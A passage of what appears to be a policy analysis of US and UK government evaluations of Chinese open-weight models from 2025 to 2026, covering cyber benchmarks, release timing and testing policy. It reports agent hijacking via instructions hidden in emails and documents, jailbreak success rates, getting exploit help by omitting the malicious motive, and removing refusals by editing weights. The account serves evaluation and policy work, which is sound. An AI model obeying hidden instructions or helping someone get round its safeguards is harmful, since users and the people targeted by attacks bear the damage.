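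CAISI may not have had much choice about whether to publish. In June 2026 Gizmodo, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged the administration to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). UK AISI published its own cyber evaluations of two American models that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

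### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI published again on 23 July, this time with UK AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had offered the model as a service since 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The assessment therefore came too late for the first release but four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, which could not be undone.

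One part of the test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% for progress towards working attacks, but it never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other part, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had given the model its initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

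The institutes' main finding was that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. But for a decision about publishing weights, the more relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the browser flaws and reached step 11 on the network, so Kimi K3 would give attackers a better model than any they could already download. The single completed attack also matters more once the weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can keep trying. Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reported.

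### DualChem

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, and most could serve either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

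Scale tested about 30 models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best was right roughly 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

The second finding is better evidence about safeguards than the accuracy scores are about danger. Scale's researchers presented DualChem as a way to study how much a model helps a novice, but a set of questions cannot replace an uplift study. The questions could help the office decide which models to test in one.

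### Testing is still voluntary

No federal order or law from 2026 is known to require testing before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, comes closest. It sets up a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Developers who volunteer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing or permit requirement.

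The White House finalised a framework for this process in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that several officials would share the review, with no single agency in charge (*Scoop*, 2026). The government also wanted to test models as close as possible to the public version. That would avoid the trouble the institutes had with the early version of o1, but it would leave developers less time to fix any problems the testers find.

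The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the work. This would help with errors in the tests, but it would not extend the framework to open models, which Axios reported are left out. That gap is bigger because testing before release matters most for open models.

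The government can still intervene without a testing law. In June 2026, it banned foreign users from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after the model was already public, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic".

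## The renamed office and its evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models, 2025 to 2026

After the tests of Sonnet and o1, every model evaluation the office is known to have published covered a Chinese model, and in most cases anyone could already download the weights. The change came after the Commerce Department gave the office a new mission and the White House told it to evaluate Chinese AI, both in the summer of 2025.

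### From safety to standards

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that US AISI would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from the office's name. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported on a draft press release that used that name and gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before.

Lutnick wanted an office that would check models without regulating them. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he said people needed a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" but said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In the June announcement, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation.

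In 2023 the Commerce Department asked the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety. NIST (2025) said CAISI would instead be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Much of the old work carried over. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, listed security guidelines, help with voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers among CAISI's tasks. The office still evaluates AI for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

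The new tasks cover most of the misuse in NIST AI 800-1. Biden's order had also named nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that evade human control through deception. The new tasks don't mention either, though the words "such as" mean they could be included.

The additions mostly concern foreign competition. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and to track how widely people use foreign AI. It was also to resist other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and to help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

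Supporters of the office were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of ARI as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. This is fair for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But the office now both promotes American AI abroad and evaluates foreign competitors, and it works for a department that wants American models to win. Its measurements may still be accurate, though readers have more reason to check which tests and comparison models it chose.

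The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed much less. The government had adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI, so CAISI became CAISSI. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and general references to NIST's staff or organisations in place of its Information Technology Laboratory.

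### The DeepSeek evaluation

In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to work with leading American developers, research frontier models from China, and publish evaluations of those models. CAISI published the first evaluation, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American reference models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built other, private ones with universities and federal agencies.

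The weights of all three DeepSeek models were already public. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI tested downloaded copies rather than DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore describe what anyone could do with the weights, but came too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

CAISI later listed many of the scores in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows some of them as percentages of tasks solved.

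| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
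| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

Lutnick summed up the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That describes the cyber results reasonably well, since the best American model led V3.1 by 30 points or more. But V3.1 scored about the same as Opus 4 on GPQA and 11 points higher on OTIS-AIME, so the quote describes the science and mathematics results poorly.

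For misuse, the most useful comparison is with gpt-oss, because its weights were also public. It scored higher than V3.1 on both cyber benchmarks, by about 6 and 10 points. CAISI gave no margins of error with these scores, so the two models may be about equally good. An attacker in September 2025 could already download an American model that was probably no worse at hacking than DeepSeek's best, so on this evidence V3.1 added little cyber risk. This reasoning does not apply to R1, which DeepSeek published in January, before gpt-oss existed.

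### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political answers

The security tests produced larger differences. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent acts for the attacker. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. To judge how often this would happen, a buyer would also need the underlying rates, because a model 12 times as likely to be hijacked would follow the instructions 12% of the time if the American rate were 1%, but 84% of the time if it were 7%.

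CAISI also tried a common jailbreak. R1-0528 then responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Only the jailbreak result bears directly on misuse, because a jailbreak lets the person using the model endanger others, while hijacking mainly endangers that person. If R1-0528 had also responded to only 8% of the requests, that would have been good news for a company offering it as a chatbot. It would not have shown that the weights were safe to publish, because users can retrain the model.

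To measure political bias, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models. Results can differ greatly with the language of the question. In the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, which used an expanded set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These results are useful to a school or newspaper choosing a model, but they have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

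None of the tests that NIST described measured biological or chemical uplift, although GPQA includes biology and chemistry questions. The jailbreak test measured whether a model responded, not whether the response would have worked. CAISI mostly compared products, whereas a misuse evaluation along the lines of NIST AI 800-1 would have started with a particular attacker and harmful task, then measured how much the model helped.

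### Objections to the comparison

Some of the criticism concerned CAISI's choice of models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. The results are therefore a limited measure of DeepSeek's position at the time, but the omission does not affect the findings on the three older models, which people could still download.

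Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, objected more broadly that CAISI's choice of benchmarks, weights and American models had shaped its conclusions. The table above supports part of this, since the size of the American lead depends heavily on whether the comparison is with GPT-5, Opus 4 or gpt-oss. CAISI addressed some of the concern in its next DeepSeek evaluation, in 2026, saying it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results.

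The cost comparison is easier to dispute. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on the 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, so it was not one of the American models that led on ability. Comparing the cost of models with similar ability is still sensible, and CAISI's 2026 results showed that it does not always favour American models.

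NIST warned that the security flaws might endanger developers, consumers and national security. A person quoted by Axios said the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert. But a hijacked agent threatens national security only if it has access to something important, and CAISI's evidence on use was mainly about downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

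That is a large increase, though it does not show who was using the models or for what. CAISI's later figures also make it less striking. One month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had at least twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

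CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks across five fields, and two of the benchmarks had private questions. DeepSeek did relatively badly on those two, as one would expect if developers tune their models to well-known public tests or select the results that suit them.

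CAISI makes the "months behind" estimate with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates model ability and test difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten.

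V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro had an even chance on a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI plots scores against release dates and looks for when the best American models reached V4 Pro's level.

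The result averages very different abilities. Each of the five fields counts equally, so cyber makes up only a fifth of the total. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5. On CAISI's set of difficult security puzzles, it scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the puzzles, against GPT-5.5's 71%. Two models could both be eight months behind overall but pose quite different cyber risks.

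Even a precise estimate of how far the model trails the American frontier would not show how dangerous it is. An eight-month lag is reassuring if the best models of eight months ago could do little harm, but if they could already help someone make a weapon, that help is now available for download. As with Kimi K3, the estimate also does not compare the model with the open models people already have.

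V4 Pro was also cheap. CAISI compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after excluding those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the short piece of text by which developers charge). V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The calculation covered only tasks that both models solved, so it left out money spent on failures, which matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

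### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The assessment was again too late to influence the model's release, but it was much closer to a misuse evaluation than the 2025 work on DeepSeek.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate estimates for overall and cyber ability. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but on cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but similar to the older Opus 4.5 on its other cyber tests. The gap therefore depends on the kind of attack, and it is safer for defenders to plan around the four-month gap. UK AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to act with the best closed models before similar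 abilities spread without the same safeguards.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test with 41 Chrome flaws, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When the institutes later used the same test on Kimi K3, they put GLM-5.2 at 24%. On the difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, about 7 points more than V4 Pro, which people could already download.

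In its safeguard tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused when CAISI then asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks with no openly malicious purpose. An attacker who leaves out the motive would therefore get help, a weakness that a simple refusal rate would have hidden. This is hard to fix because a defender testing a company's software may make the same request.

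GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong protocol would have scored well. The test is therefore evidence of weak safeguards but provides very little evidence about uplift.

CAISI tested only the model's original weights. It acknowledged that users can edit the weights to remove refusals, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It would have been natural to test a modified version, in line with NIST's first draft.

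GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking surprisingly well. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI hid in emails, calendar events and documents worked. An automated system that tailored attacks to each model had more success, and the closed American models resisted those attacks for longer. Still, not all Chinese models evidently share the weakness that DeepSeek showed in 2025.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

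Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It worked with vetted security partners during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. This resembles the staged release that NIST's second draft recommends for open models, although two weeks is a short time to learn how people misuse a model.

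CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. It may have begun testing earlier, but its public findings came too late to inform Z.ai's decision to release them. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the release gave attackers a model with stronger cyber capabilities than any they could download before.

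In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, they got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had found gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards two months earlier.

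Fasano and colleagues also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, because both can build a complete cyberattack without human help. GLM-5.3 is probably worse at it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Attackers could download GLM-5.3's weights on the same day as defenders.
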